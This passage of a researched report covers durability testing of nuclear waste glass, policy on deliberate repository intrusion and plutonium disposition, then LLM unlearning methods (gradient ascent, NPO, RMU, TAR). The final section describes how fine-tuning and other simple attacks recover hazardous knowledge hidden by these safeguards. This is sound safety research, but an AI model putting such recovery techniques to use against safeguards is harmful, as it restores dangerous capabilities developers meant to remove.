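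The trial also showed that a seven-day test does not need agitation. Radiation did not significantly affect the durability of the glass, and steel and Teflon vessels gave similar results for non-radioactive glass. Filtering the water improved precision enough that the developers made it compulsory.

A larger trial followed in 1988 and 1989, with seven laboratories and four glasses. One of the seven, the Materials Characterization Center, sent each laboratory a kit containing crushed and sieved glass, clean vessels, filters and instructions. It also sent a solution of known composition for them to analyse, which allowed it to distinguish errors in the chemical analysis from differences in how the laboratories did the leaching. Each laboratory tested every glass at least once a week for three weeks.

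Repeat tests by a single researcher varied by about 2%. The combined variation within and between laboratories was 7.5 to 10%. The Center concluded that an experienced laboratory could tell apart, with 95% confidence, two glasses that differed by only 10%. This was about four times better than in a similar trial of MCC-1, an older test on solid pieces of glass.

The analysis also showed that static electricity made very fine dust cling to the larger grains, and that this dust added to the release by an amount that varied between samples. Dust has far more surface per gram than the grains do, so a small quantity can matter. The developers added a washing step to remove the dust.

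A separate study at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory found that washing made repeat tests agree better but might make the test less sensitive to differences between glasses. ASTM also warns that washing may remove any soluble crystals in the glass before the test begins, and these may be the material that would have leached fastest. Laboratories then have to allow for this, for instance by analysing the wash water.

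The seven laboratories received glass that was already crushed, so the trial did not measure how much results vary when laboratories prepare their own samples. In a later trial on radioactive glass, Argonne National Laboratory and Savannah River each ground, sieved, washed and leached the glass by remote control, and their results for boron, sodium, lithium and silicon agreed to within 10%. This is weaker evidence than the larger trial because only two laboratories took part, but it shows that the test works on real waste glass in a shielded cell.

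### The benchmark glass and the pass mark

The benchmark is the Environmental Assessment (EA) glass. Its composition comes from the 1982 assessment in which the Department of Energy compared possible waste forms for Savannah River. *Characterization of the Defense Waste Processing Facility (DWPF) Environmental Assessment (EA) Glass* (Jantzen, Bibler and colleagues, 1993) describes a 1,000-pound (about 450 kg) batch that a commercial glassmaker produced so that every waste producer could use the same material. The batch contains no uranium, unlike the glass in the assessment, because uranium would have made it harder to handle and ship.

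Four researchers ran the PCT on this glass in three kinds of vessel and produced 42 sets of results. The table gives the mean normalised releases, and the last column shows each mean minus two standard deviations.

| Element | Mean release (g/L) | Standard deviation (g/L) | Mean minus two standard deviations (g/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boron | 16.695 | 1.222 | 14.3 |
| Lithium | 9.565 | 0.735 | 8.1 |
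| Sodium | 13.346 | 0.902 | 11.5 |

Under WAPS 1.3, the mean normalised releases of lithium, sodium and boron from a production glass must each be lower than those of the EA glass. One acceptable way to show compliance, according to the specification, is for the mean for each waste type to be at least two standard deviations below the EA mean. If the standard deviations are those in the table, this margin is 14 to 15%, which is reasonable for a test whose results differ by up to 10% between laboratories.

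The glass in the worked example, with a boron release of 1 g/L, would pass easily, since the EA glass released almost 17 times as much. The EA glass is not very durable in this test, losing about a sixth of its boron in a week. The same four researchers also tested a reference glass called ARM-1, which released about 60 mg of silicon per litre, compared with nearly 900 for the EA glass. Silicon is a main ingredient of glasses like these, so differences in composition are unlikely to explain most of that gap. The pass mark therefore excludes poor glass, but a glass can meet it without being especially durable.

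The benchmark figures are measurements, so they have their own uncertainty. Jantzen and colleagues found that which researcher ran the test affected the results more than which vessel was used. One researcher had made a dilution error, and some of those results were still outliers after correction. The team kept the outliers to capture the largest error likely to arise between researchers. Keeping them probably increased the standard deviations and therefore the suggested margin.

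### Why boron, lithium and sodium?

The test measures these three elements because they leave the glass easily and mostly stay dissolved, so the amount in the water is close to the amount the glass has lost. None of them is the radioactive hazard that disposal is meant to contain, but other elements would give misleadingly low results. The EA glass had a normalised silicon release of 3.9 g/L, less than a quarter of its boron release, because water can dissolve only a limited amount of silica and some of it remains in the altered layer. Plutonium and americium can stick to the walls of a steel vessel instead of staying in the water.

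Boron, lithium and sodium stand in for technetium-99, a long-lived radioactive product of nuclear fission. According to Jantzen and Bibler, technetium-99 leaves high-level waste glass faster than any other radioactive element, and its maximum normalised release is the same as theirs. A laboratory can therefore use the boron release to estimate the maximum likely release of any radioactive element.

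Boron is also much easier to measure than technetium-99, which makes up only about four parts per million of the glass. At a normalised release of 1 g/L, the water would contain about 4 micrograms of technetium per litre, compared with 30 milligrams of boron in the worked example.

This relationship took years to establish. Jantzen and Bibler cite eight studies of how radioactive elements are released, published between 1979 and 1996, and warn that the relationship may not hold for other waste forms. Even a well-tested indicator can fail when the material changes, and the same concern would apply to any indicator used to test model weights.

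Measuring boron alone may not be enough to test a glass-ceramic, which is part glass and part crystal. One such waste form is about a quarter borosilicate glass and three-quarters ceramic, mostly a mineral called sodalite. All the boron is in the glass, so a boron measurement would not reveal radioactive material escaping from the sodalite. A laboratory has to find a separate indicator for each part, unless long study has shown that a part is inert and contains nothing radioactive. Results can also be less precise. When four laboratories tested this material, their boron results had a relative standard deviation of 19%, about twice the pooled figure for ordinary waste glass.

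### From the melter to the canister

Nobody could run a week-long test on every canister before deciding whether to pour the next one. WAPS 1.3 allows producers to make the comparison with the EA glass indirectly, and in practice most of the assurance comes from controlling how the glass is made. Jantzen and Bibler describe the reasoning as a chain:

**process control → composition control → dissolution rate control → performance control → acceptable performance**

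A plant can control the composition of its glass by controlling what enters the melter. Composition largely determines how fast the glass dissolves in the test, and researchers have measured this relationship on many glasses. A plant can therefore analyse a batch of feed, use a model to predict the PCT result of the glass it will make, and adjust the batch before melting it.

The Defense Waste Processing Facility planned to establish these links in stages. Researchers would first make reference glasses at the extremes of the expected composition range and show that they were acceptable. The plant would then run with non-radioactive material to test its equipment and controls. It would feed the melter from large, well-mixed batches, each of which would stay the same for about four months. Once radioactive production began, staff would record each canister's contents. They have also run the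 PCT on samples from the molten glass stream to confirm that the product matched the predictions.

Under the specifications, a canister that fails to meet a requirement is not automatically rejected. The producer reports the fault and proposes a remedy, and reviewers decide each case separately.

West Valley used the same approach on a smaller scale. *Vitrification Process Control at the West Valley Demonstration Project* (Palmer, Drobot and Barnes, 1999) describes process control as the key to meeting the specifications. By January 1999 the plant had filled about 232 canisters, and the waste in its tank was becoming more dilute.

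This system depends on knowing the limits within which the models are accurate. A glass with a composition outside the range researchers have studied could dissolve faster than predicted, and careful control of the melter would then reproduce that flaw in every canister. Plants therefore need new tests, not just new calculations, when the waste changes.

### What does a pass show?

A passing result shows that a sample dissolved more slowly than the EA glass under one set of conditions. If process records and a series of earlier results support it, the result is also good evidence that the plant is making the kind of glass it intended to make. ASTM uses "consistently controlled" in this sense, to mean that the product's durability stays consistent when compared with a standard or a target.

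Passing the test doesn't show that the glass will be safe in a repository. The test uses pure water, while buried glass will be exposed to groundwater containing salts and silica. The water in the test is also still, and there is so little of it that the glass changes its chemistry. With the EA glass, the pH rose to an average of 11.85, far more alkaline than most groundwater. The test also ends after a week, well before some glasses begin to corrode quickly again. Two glasses with the same result may behave quite differently over the following centuries.

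The last link in the chain, from controlled to acceptable performance, therefore needs other evidence. Jantzen and Bibler define acceptable performance for a uniform waste glass as an acceptably low dissolution rate. The acceptable rate depends on the repository and the dose that regulators permit, so a glass might be safe at a very good site despite failing the PCT, or unsafe at a bad site despite passing it.

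Jantzen and Bibler see some connection between PCT results and long-term behaviour, citing studies that relate the results to longer leach tests and to burial experiments. These studies support the idea that the test measures a property of the glass and not just an artefact of the procedure. But the comparisons rely on scaling by surface area, volume and time, which can't extend a seven-day result to thousands of years.

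### What other tests add

Laboratories use other leach tests to measure what the PCT does not. The single-pass flow-through test, for example, measures the forward rate, which is a required input for repository models.

The vapour hydration test exposes glass to steam at 200 °C to reach late stages of corrosion quickly. Jantzen and Bibler report that the EA glass took six days to reach a given stage in this test, 56 days at 90 °C in a PCT with ten times the usual surface area per volume of water, and more than 313 days at about the usual ratio. The test is useful for finding out which minerals eventually form, although the reactions at 200 °C may differ from those in a cool repository.

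Another test, the Toxicity Characteristic Leaching Procedure, checks whether a glass legally counts as hazardous waste because of its chemical content. It measures how much chromium, lead and other toxic metals leach from small pieces of the glass in about 18 hours at room temperature. A glass can pass the PCT and still leach enough metal to count as hazardous waste.

### How the tests are used now

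Savannah River is still the main example of the system in production. *Reevaluation of Vitrified High-Level Waste Form Criteria for Potential Cost Savings* reported that the plant had filled more than 3,500 canisters since 1996. All of them met the specifications and were ready to ship to a federal repository. Before the plant switches to a new batch of sludge, researchers make trial glasses and run the PCT on them to check that the models still apply.

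At Hanford, researchers are using the PCT to decide which glasses the high-level waste plant could make. Reiser and colleagues tested two sets of samples of their 50 experimental glasses. They cooled one set quickly and the other slowly, to imitate the centre of a canister, where crystals have more time to grow. Six glasses in each set exceeded the EA limits, which is unsurprising because the team deliberately included extreme compositions. One glass also exceeded the plant's chromium limit in the toxicity test.

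The team's limits are the 1993 means, rounded to two decimal places, with no margin subtracted. The report also uses a design limit on the average release of the three elements, which only three of the quickly cooled glasses and four of the slowly cooled ones failed. Some glasses therefore met this limit but released too much of at least one element.

Small changes in composition can save a lot of money. Reiser and colleagues cite an estimate that putting more minimally treated waste into each batch of glass could shorten the Hanford clean-up by 5 to 10 years and save between $12.5 billion and $25 billion. A plant therefore has good reason to work close to the acceptance limit, and the closer it gets, the more it depends on a precise test and accurate models.

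## What does the nuclear field do about people who want the material back?

The nuclear field handles deliberate recovery of waste separately from accidental disturbance. Repository safety assessments consider someone who drills into buried waste without knowing it is there, but they generally leave out someone who knows what is there and wants it. Preventing deliberate recovery falls under arms control and international safeguards, where the main concern is plutonium. Specialists in those fields have their own criteria for how hard recovery should be, and they don't apply them using leach tests, which measure what water does to waste.

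### Why safety assessments leave out deliberate intrusion

In 1995, a working group of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) published the usual definitions of inadvertent and intentional intrusion into a repository. Intrusion is inadvertent if people break into a repository or damage its barriers because they do not know where it is, have forgotten what it is for, or do not understand what will happen. It is intentional if they know about the waste and the consequences of disturbing it. Wilmot, Wickham and Galson (1999) reviewed six countries' rules for the Swedish regulator in *Elements of a Regulatory Strategy for the Consideration of Future Human Actions*. Most of the recent regulations made this distinction and required developers to assess only inadvertent intrusion. Swiss rules excluded intentional intrusion, and UK guidance did not require a quantitative risk assessment of it.

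The usual reason for setting deliberate intrusion aside concerns responsibility. Many national regulators draw on the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). In the consultation draft of *Radiological Protection in Geological Disposal of Long-Lived Solid Radioactive Waste* (2011), the ICRP excluded deliberate intrusion because it did not think the current generation was responsible for protecting "a person who is aware of the nature of the facility". Anderson, Galson and Patera report in *The Assessment of Future Human Actions at Radioactive Waste Disposal Sites* that the NEA group had similarly thought assessments could ignore actions by people who knew the risks. As Wilmot and colleagues summarise the NEA's argument, a society cannot protect later societies from their own actions if those later societies understand what the actions could do.

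Future generations might also have good reasons to reopen a repository. In a 1996 report, SKB, the company responsible for Sweden's nuclear waste, treated intentional intrusion as a freedom that later generations should have, for example to repair the repository or use the spent fuel as a resource. SKB therefore wanted knowledge of the site to last as long as possible.

These arguments apply to people who would mainly endanger themselves, not to a thief who wants to use the material against somebody else. They also don't imply that deliberate intrusion would be harmless. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency includes it in a catalogue of events relevant to repository safety because it would compromise the barriers. The agency also notes that removing waste could do more damage to the environment than investigating it. A safety assessment that omits deliberate intrusion therefore provides no evidence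 that the waste would resist it.

Accidental intrusion is difficult to assess because it depends on how people will live thousands of years from now. The ICRP saw no scientific basis for predicting such behaviour, and advised against including its probability in calculations that regulators compare with dose or risk limits. In the final recommendations, *Radiological Protection in Geological Disposal of Long-lived Solid Radioactive Waste*, Weiss, Larsson and colleagues (2013) put accidental intrusion outside the design basis, the range of events a repository's designers plan for. They instead recommend a site and a design that make intrusion less likely. The main way to do this is to bury the waste deep and far from valuable minerals.

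Assessors then work through a few simplified scenarios based on present-day technology. SKB's *Handling of future human actions, PSAR version* (2023) does this for a repository for short-lived waste, not high-level waste. SKB assumed that people would remember the site for at least 300 years after closure. It calculated that a crew drilling into the waste would receive a dose of at most 0.014 millisieverts (mSv). People drinking from a well drilled into one of the vaults in the year 3000 could receive 1.3 mSv a year. This is slightly above the 1 mSv level below which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) considers further efforts against intrusion unwarranted. SKB did not estimate how likely either event was.

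An accidental intruder can become a deliberate one. SKB counts any drilling after the drillers recognise the hazard as deliberate and excludes it from its assessment. *Role of Human Intrusion in Decision-Making for Radioactive Waste Disposal* (Seitz, Kumano and colleagues, 2016) reports that an IAEA project with participants from more than 20 countries discussed the same question and also excluded deliberate acts.

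### The spent-fuel standard

After the Cold War, the United States declared about 50 tonnes of plutonium surplus, according to S&P Global. Weapons plutonium decays far too slowly to wait for it to become harmless, so the government needed a disposal method that would make reuse difficult. In 1994, a National Academy of Sciences committee proposed the spent-fuel standard, under which surplus weapons plutonium should become roughly as hard to obtain and use in weapons as the plutonium in spent fuel from civilian reactors.

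People soon disagreed about what "roughly" allowed. In 1998, at the Department of Energy's request, the National Academy of Sciences set up a panel to clarify the standard and apply it to the Department's two preferred disposal methods. One was to immobilise the plutonium with high-level waste. The other was to use it in mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, which contains plutonium and uranium, and then dispose of the spent fuel. The Academy's *Charge to the Panel* limited the work to the final products, so the panel did not assess how easily someone could steal the plutonium during processing.

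The spent-fuel standard is relative, so it doesn't specify how many months or how much money recovery should take. The National Academy of Sciences' *Clarifying the Spent-Fuel Standard*, part of the panel's final report in 2000, explains that the world already had many hundreds of tonnes of civilian plutonium in spent fuel. If the surplus plutonium is no easier to recover than that, it adds little to the existing danger, and a would-be thief has no particular reason to choose it.

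Spent fuel is an awkward reference for a relative standard because it becomes easier to handle as it ages. Between about 5 and 100 years after the fuel leaves the reactor, most of its penetrating radiation comes from caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years. As its reference, the panel chose a fuel assembly, a bundle of fuel rods, from an ordinary light-water reactor 30 years after its removal. This was about the middle of the age range the panel expected for US spent fuel in 2020. After another 30 years, the same assembly would give off about half as much radiation. An object that matches spent fuel today could therefore keep matching it indefinitely while both become easier to steal.

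### Why guards and vaults do not count

Only intrinsic barriers count towards the standard, meaning properties of the object itself such as its weight, its radioactivity, and the difficulty of separating out the plutonium. Vaults, fences, alarms, guards and ordinary shipping casks do not count. The panel assessed the smallest item that anyone other than the host state could realistically remove without first taking it apart, which for spent fuel is the fuel assembly.

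The panel defended this rule by pointing out that if guards and vaults counted, pure plutonium metal would meet the standard in a strong enough vault. The United States would not accept that arrangement for Russia's surplus plutonium, since Russia could open the vault whenever it liked. Guards and vaults may also be less reliable than the material's physical properties, and their reliability is harder to demonstrate. A country that makes its own plutonium hard to reuse sends a stronger signal that it means to keep its arms reductions than one that only locks the plutonium up.

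Meeting the standard is necessary but not sufficient. Spent fuel still has to be guarded because it can be stolen and processed, so plutonium that is only as hard to recover also needs guards, monitoring and eventually burial. The panel wanted these protections to become stronger as the radiation faded and the technology for processing spent fuel spread.

The spent fuel standard also sets both a lower and an upper limit on how well the surplus plutonium should be protected. With less protection, it would be an unusually attractive target. More protection would bring little benefit while so much civilian plutonium remained in ordinary spent fuel, and it could even do harm, because extra processing gives people more opportunities to steal the material and delay leaves it in a more usable form for longer. The upper limit is reasonable only because there is so much civilian plutonium, and there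 would be no reason to keep it if that plutonium disappeared.

### Three threats and eleven barriers

The panel considered three kinds of people who might want the plutonium.

| Threat | Amount sought | Access and ability | Concern about detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host state takes it back for its own weapons | Several hundred to thousands of kilograms | Unrestricted access, high technical ability | Negligible if the state acts openly, very substantial if it acts in secret |
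| Theft for another state | Tens of kilograms to perhaps 200 kg | Thieves have limited time and equipment; the state's technical ability is moderately high | High during theft and transport, moderate to high afterwards |
| Theft for a subnational group, such as terrorists | As little as enough for one weapon | Limited time and equipment, lower technical ability | High throughout |

An obstacle that stops one of these adversaries may barely slow another. A heavy, radioactive object is little trouble for a host state, which already has cranes, shielded buildings and trained staff, but it could be a serious problem for thieves with a few minutes and a lorry.

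The panel listed eleven barriers in three groups: those that make it harder to acquire the plutonium, to separate it from other material, and to use it in a weapon. It then rated the importance of each barrier against each threat as zero, low, moderate or high. It chose a coarse scale because a finer one would have implied more precision than the judgements had. These are five of the ratings:

| Barrier | Host state | Theft for another state | Theft for a subnational group |
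|---|---|---|---|
| Weight and bulk of the item | Zero to low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Low concentration of plutonium, so that thieves must take more material | Zero to low | High | High |
| Radiation hazard while acquiring it | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Difficulty of chemical separation | Low | Moderate to high | High |
| Mix of plutonium isotopes differing from weapons grade | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

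The isotope barrier is unusual because it matters less against the weakest group, terrorists. A host state that recovers weapons-grade plutonium can use existing weapon designs without new nuclear tests, so a different isotope mix would be a real inconvenience. A terrorist group would probably accept a much less predictable weapon.

The panel gave the three threats equal weight, since the most worrying one could change with time and circumstances. It thought none was likely in the near future. Separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium were still available in more convenient forms, and anyone seeking weapons material would try those first.

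### Why there is no formula

The Department of Energy and others wanted a more precise standard. The panel considered a formula that would combine all the characteristics into a single result, but concluded that it would be very difficult to construct and might not be desirable.

The importance of each barrier depends on the threat, and spent fuel varies so much in type, age and radioactivity that there is no single value to match. A product may also be weaker than spent fuel in one respect and stronger in another, so a formula would have to set how much extra weight, say, makes up for lower radiation. Closing a small gap may not be worth the delay. The panel therefore asked experienced people to judge "How close to spent fuel is close enough?" and used the matrix to organise their judgement.

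The National Academy of Sciences' *Evaluating Pu Disposition Forms Against the Standard* compares four products with typical spent fuel, rating each as better, comparable, worse or much worse on every barrier. It loosely describes the final step as "summing" the ratings. Spent MOX fuel from light-water reactors met the standard. It contained two to three times as much plutonium as ordinary spent fuel, but it was also more radioactive. Spent MOX fuel from Canadian heavy-water reactors failed, partly because each assembly weighed only 24 kg. A version with 40 of those assemblies welded into a rack was marginal.

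This method makes disagreements easier to locate, because a critic can point to a particular rating or weight. The answer is not reproducible in the way a leach test is, and no second panel rated the same four products. Adding up barriers also assumes they are reasonably independent, which was doubtful for the fourth product.

### The can-in-canister review

The Academy's committee had originally considered mixing plutonium directly into molten high-level waste glass, which would have spread the plutonium and the highly radioactive waste through the same block. In 1995 the committee judged that this would meet the standard. The Department of Energy later decided that this method would be difficult and expensive. Glass that could hold enough plutonium had to be heated to about 1,475 °C, but the caesium meant to provide the radiation barrier evaporates above 1,200 °C.

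The replacement was called can-in-canister. Workers would put the plutonium in ceramic discs, seal the discs in steel cans, and fix the cans to a frame inside a large canister. They would then pour glass containing radioactive waste around the cans. Each finished canister would be 3 m tall, weigh about 2,500 kg and hold just under 30 kg of plutonium. Disposing of 17 tonnes would take 578 canisters.

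The Department expected the ceramic to withstand groundwater in a repository better than glass. But the radioactive waste now surrounded the plutonium instead of being mixed with it, which made resistance to theft less certain. If thieves could separate the cans from the glass at the site, they could leave most of the weight and radiation behind.

A red team, a group assigned to look for weaknesses as an attacker would, examined an early design at Sandia National Laboratories and argued in 1996 that knowledgeable attackers might separate the cans quite quickly. The Academy's panel relied partly on this finding in its interim report of July 1999, which concluded that nobody could tell whether the design matched spent fuel on this barrier without substantial analysis and physical testing.

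Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which led the development, replied that the panel had assessed an obsolete design. Its engineers accepted that the earlier version might have been vulnerable, but they had since strengthened the structure. They believed that attacking the new version would take longer than thieves would plausibly have, and that an attack violent enough to remove the glass would most probably scatter the plutonium too widely to collect.

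Some members of the original red team briefly looked again and found the changes consistent with "high levels of proliferation resistance". But they did no detailed analysis or tests, and they too concluded that high confidence would require both. The panel therefore repeated its request. In its final report, the panel judged this barrier to be somewhere between comparable to that of spent fuel and much worse, and said there was no adequate basis for narrowing the range.

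The uncertainty affected other ratings too. The panel rated the canister better than spent fuel for weight because it was 4 to 10 times heavier than a fuel assembly. That advantage would disappear if thieves could take the cans and leave the canister. To avoid counting the same weakness twice, the panel assumed in its later comparisons that the canister would reach the thieves' workshop intact. The later ratings are useful only if that assumption holds.

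The canister's radiation barrier would match that of spent fuel only if the glass contained enough caesium. Savannah River's process for extracting caesium from its tank waste had failed, and the site did not expect a replacement before about 2010.

Livermore also objected that critics applied the standard more narrowly than the Academy had intended. Its paper *The spent fuel standard* (1999) argues that they should have considered the total barrier, and concludes on that basis that plutonium in a can-in-canister would be less accessible than plutonium in spent fuel. The objection has some merit, because the standard concerns overall difficulty and the panel let strengths compensate for weaknesses. But the developers could not establish how strong the total barrier was while one of its largest components was untested, especially since that component's failure would weaken several others.

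The panel thought the design could meet the standard, provided that tests of its resistance to attack at the site went well and the developers made any later processing of the plutonium easier to detect. It thought so even though the plutonium would still be weapons grade and thieves who had extracted the ceramic would have less material to process than with spent fuel.

The redesign was a sensible response to the red team, but it meant that the most detailed attack study no longer applied to the product under review. Fixing a known weakness is evidence only about that weakness, so the developers still needed someone to attack the new design. The panel did not accept their engineering argument as a substitute.

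### What happened to the surplus plutonium

The Department of Energy cancelled the immobilisation programme in 2002, before it had made any canisters containing weapons plutonium. It chose MOX fuel instead, then abandoned its unfinished fuel plant in 2018 because of the cost.

By then it had an alternative called dilute and dispose. Workers would mix the plutonium with other material and bury it at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository in New Mexico. In 2016 the government approved this method for 6 tonnes, and the first shipment arrived in December 2022, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2025). The Department planned to extend the method to 34 tonnes at an estimated cost of $20 billion, a figure reported in the New York Times' *U.S. Seeks to Give Weapons Grade Plutonium to Start Ups for Fuel* (2026).

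Dilution was a problem for an agreement that the United States and Russia would each dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium. Russia wanted both countries to use the plutonium as reactor fuel, which changes its mix of isotopes. Dilution leaves it weapons grade, and Vladimir Putin complained in 2016 that the United States would be able to recover it. He suspended the agreement that October. He may have had other motives, but his complaint concerned the host-state threat in the Academy's matrix.

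US policy changed again in May 2025, when President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to halt its "dilute and dispose" programme and offer surplus plutonium to companies as fuel for advanced reactors. The Department's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) notes an exception for its legal obligations to South Carolina, which require it to remove about 9.5 tonnes of plutonium from the state. In October 2025 the Department invited companies to apply for 19.7 tonnes, but the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US Department of Energy makes plutonium available to industry* (2025) points out that the Department did not rule out returning some of this to dilution.

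The Department of Energy selected five companies in 2026 to negotiate for surplus plutonium, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE selects five companies to negotiate receipt of surplus U.S. plutonium*. The companies would pay to build, run and decommission the processing facilities. In June the Department of Energy (2026) presented the plan as a way to turn a "government waste liability into a national energy asset". Critics call the plan risky, and Kovac (2026) points out in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* that the United States has no reactors of the kind that run on MOX fuel.

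The United States has therefore changed its main plan for this plutonium three times since the panel reported. None of the changes was a return to weapons production, but they show why the panel did not want to rely on a government's current intentions, since a later administration may see a use for material that an earlier one treated as waste.

### When international safeguards end

The IAEA uses a different criterion for when to stop tracking nuclear material. Most countries without nuclear weapons have agreed to let it verify that they are not diverting material to weapons. Under the IAEA's 1972 model agreement, these safeguards end if the Agency determines that the material has been consumed, diluted until it is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity, or become "practicably irrecoverable".

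The agreement sets no numerical threshold for that phrase. The IAEA has to decide whether waste qualifies, taking into account the amount, concentration and form of the nuclear material in it. The potential adversary is the state that owns the waste, which may have its own reprocessing industry. Recovery therefore has to be impractical even for a capable government, which is a more demanding test than resistance to a few thieves.

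Vitrified waste from ordinary reprocessing can meet the criterion, mainly because reprocessing has already removed nearly all the plutonium. The glass also helps, since a state would have to break it down before extracting the little that remains. Meeting the criterion would be much harder for a can-in-canister holding almost 30 kg of plutonium, however slowly the ceramic leached.

IAEA advisers concluded in 1988 that spent fuel would not become practicably irrecoverable even after burial in a sealed repository, so safeguards have to continue there. Wilmot and colleagues likewise expected that monitoring might have to continue after a spent-fuel repository closed. Plutonium could therefore meet the spent-fuel standard exactly and still be too recoverable for the IAEA to stop monitoring it. The Academy asked whether surplus plutonium would add to an existing danger, whereas the IAEA asks whether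 the material is still dangerous enough to monitor.

The IAEA also plans for the possibility that a state will return to waste that is no longer under safeguards. Under the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that many countries have accepted, states must tell the Agency where they keep such waste if it is intermediate- or high-level and contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium. They must also give 180 days' notice before processing it again to separate its elements.

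## Does unlearning remove a capability or only hide it?

Most unlearning methods tested so far hide knowledge more than they remove it. They can lower a model's score on a dangerous subject to the level of guessing, but a little further training usually restores most of the lost performance. Some methods published in 2026 hold up much better in their developers' own tests, but similar claims have looked weaker when others tested them.

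### How researchers measure forgetting

Unlearning usually starts with two collections of text. The forget set covers the knowledge the developer wants to remove, and the retain set covers things the model should still know. The developer then trains the finished model to minimise a number called the loss, which rises when the model does well on the forget set or changes on the retain set.

Many of these studies measure the result with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The questions stand in for hazardous knowledge by covering topics close to it, and experts removed any they considered sensitive. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. To check that a model has kept its other abilities, researchers often use MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects.

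### Gradient ascent and NPO

Ordinary training raises the probability that a model gives to the text it is trained on. Gradient ascent, one of the earliest approaches, does the opposite with the forget set. It minimises

**L = E[log π(x)]**

where π(x) is the probability the model gives to a text x, and E is the average over the forget set. This loss has no lower limit, because the logarithm keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. Training therefore keeps pushing until the model produces nonsense on every subject. Adding a term for the retain set helps, but developers still have to balance the two terms carefully.

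*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a "simple drop-in fix" known as NPO. Its loss can be written as

**L = (2/β) · E[log(1 + (π(x)/π₀(x))^β)]**

where π₀(x) is the probability from the original model and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss cannot fall below zero, which *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) gives as the reason that NPO is more stable.

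The formula also shows how NPO's pressure to forget weakens as the model's probability for x falls. If r is the ratio π(x)/π₀(x), NPO's gradient is 2r^β/(1 + r^β) times that of gradient ascent. At the start r is 1, so the two gradients are equal. With β at 0.9, the value used in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), this factor falls to about 3% of its initial value once the probability is a hundredth of its original value. If β is close to zero, the factor stays near 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

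Both losses depend only on the probability of the model's output. Any change to the weights that makes the unwanted text unlikely will reduce both losses, even if the knowledge behind the text remains in the weights.

NPO has held up poorly under retraining. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), which mainly proposes a different way to pretrain, found that ten steps of fine-tuning reversed NPO's removal of the Harry Potter books. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), NPO cut a model's score on the WMDP biology questions to 26%, but retraining on 60 examples raised it to 63%, close to the 63.7% that Li and colleagues had measured for the same model before unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, attributes this fragility to NPO leaving the weights at a point where very small changes are enough to undo the unlearning.

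### RMU

Li and colleagues published a method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) along with their benchmark. It works on activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next as it processes a token (a word or part of a word). RMU trains the model so that hazardous text produces large activations in a fixed, random direction at one chosen layer. Later layers then have trouble making sense of them. The loss is

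**L = E_forget[‖M(t) − c·u‖²] + α · E_retain[‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²]**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M(t) | activations of the altered model at the chosen layer for token t |
| M₀(t) | activations of the original model at the same layer |
| u | random direction, which stays the same throughout training |
| c | target size of the activations on hazardous text |
| α | weight given to keeping other activations unchanged |

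The first term of RMU's loss scrambles the model's activations on the forget set, and the second preserves them on the retain set. In practice, RMU changes weights in only three layers.

The results looked good when Li and colleagues tested the models without retraining them:

| Model | WMDP biology, before and after | WMDP cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
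| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

RMU lowered MMLU scores only slightly overall, but it also removed much of the models' knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the correct answers from the activations. The classifiers did little better than guessing, which the researchers took as a sign that the change was more than superficial. But they also wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it alters so few layers. They had proposed it mainly for models that stay on a developer's servers, where users cannot change the weights.

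Later work has supported their caution. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), for example, acknowledges that two newer methods of the same kind may not truly erase knowledge and are not robust to attempts to recover it.

### Training against simulated tampering

Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all change how the model behaves at release, and their losses take no account of what somebody might do to it afterwards. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) tried to fix this with a method called TAR. At each stage of training, the developer simulates a fine-tuning attack on the current model and measures how harmful the attacked version is. The developer then adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the same kind of attack will achieve less. As Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, write it, the loss is essentially

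**L = E[L_harm(attack(θ))] + λ · L_retain(θ)**

where θ is the model's weights, the average is over a chosen set of simulated attacks, and λ sets how much importance training gives to preserving ordinary abilities.

TAR's developers tested it against 26 different fine-tuning attacks in biosecurity and 24 each in chemical security and cybersecurity. It withstood many that defeated earlier safeguards. However, its resistance varied against attacks that differed from those used in its training, so the results support claims only about the kinds of attack tested.

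Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) warn against relying too heavily on safeguards of this kind, based on several case studies in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Kuo and colleagues found that simple techniques without fine-tuning also made TAR-protected models give harmful answers more often. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues more generally that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance. The can-in-canister design for surplus plutonium had a similar problem, because strengthening it against one known attack did not establish how well it would resist others.

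### Do independent facts come back?

If a model answers correctly after being fine-tuned on facts it had supposedly forgotten, that is weak evidence that it had kept them, because the fine-tuning may have taught it the facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that avoids this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

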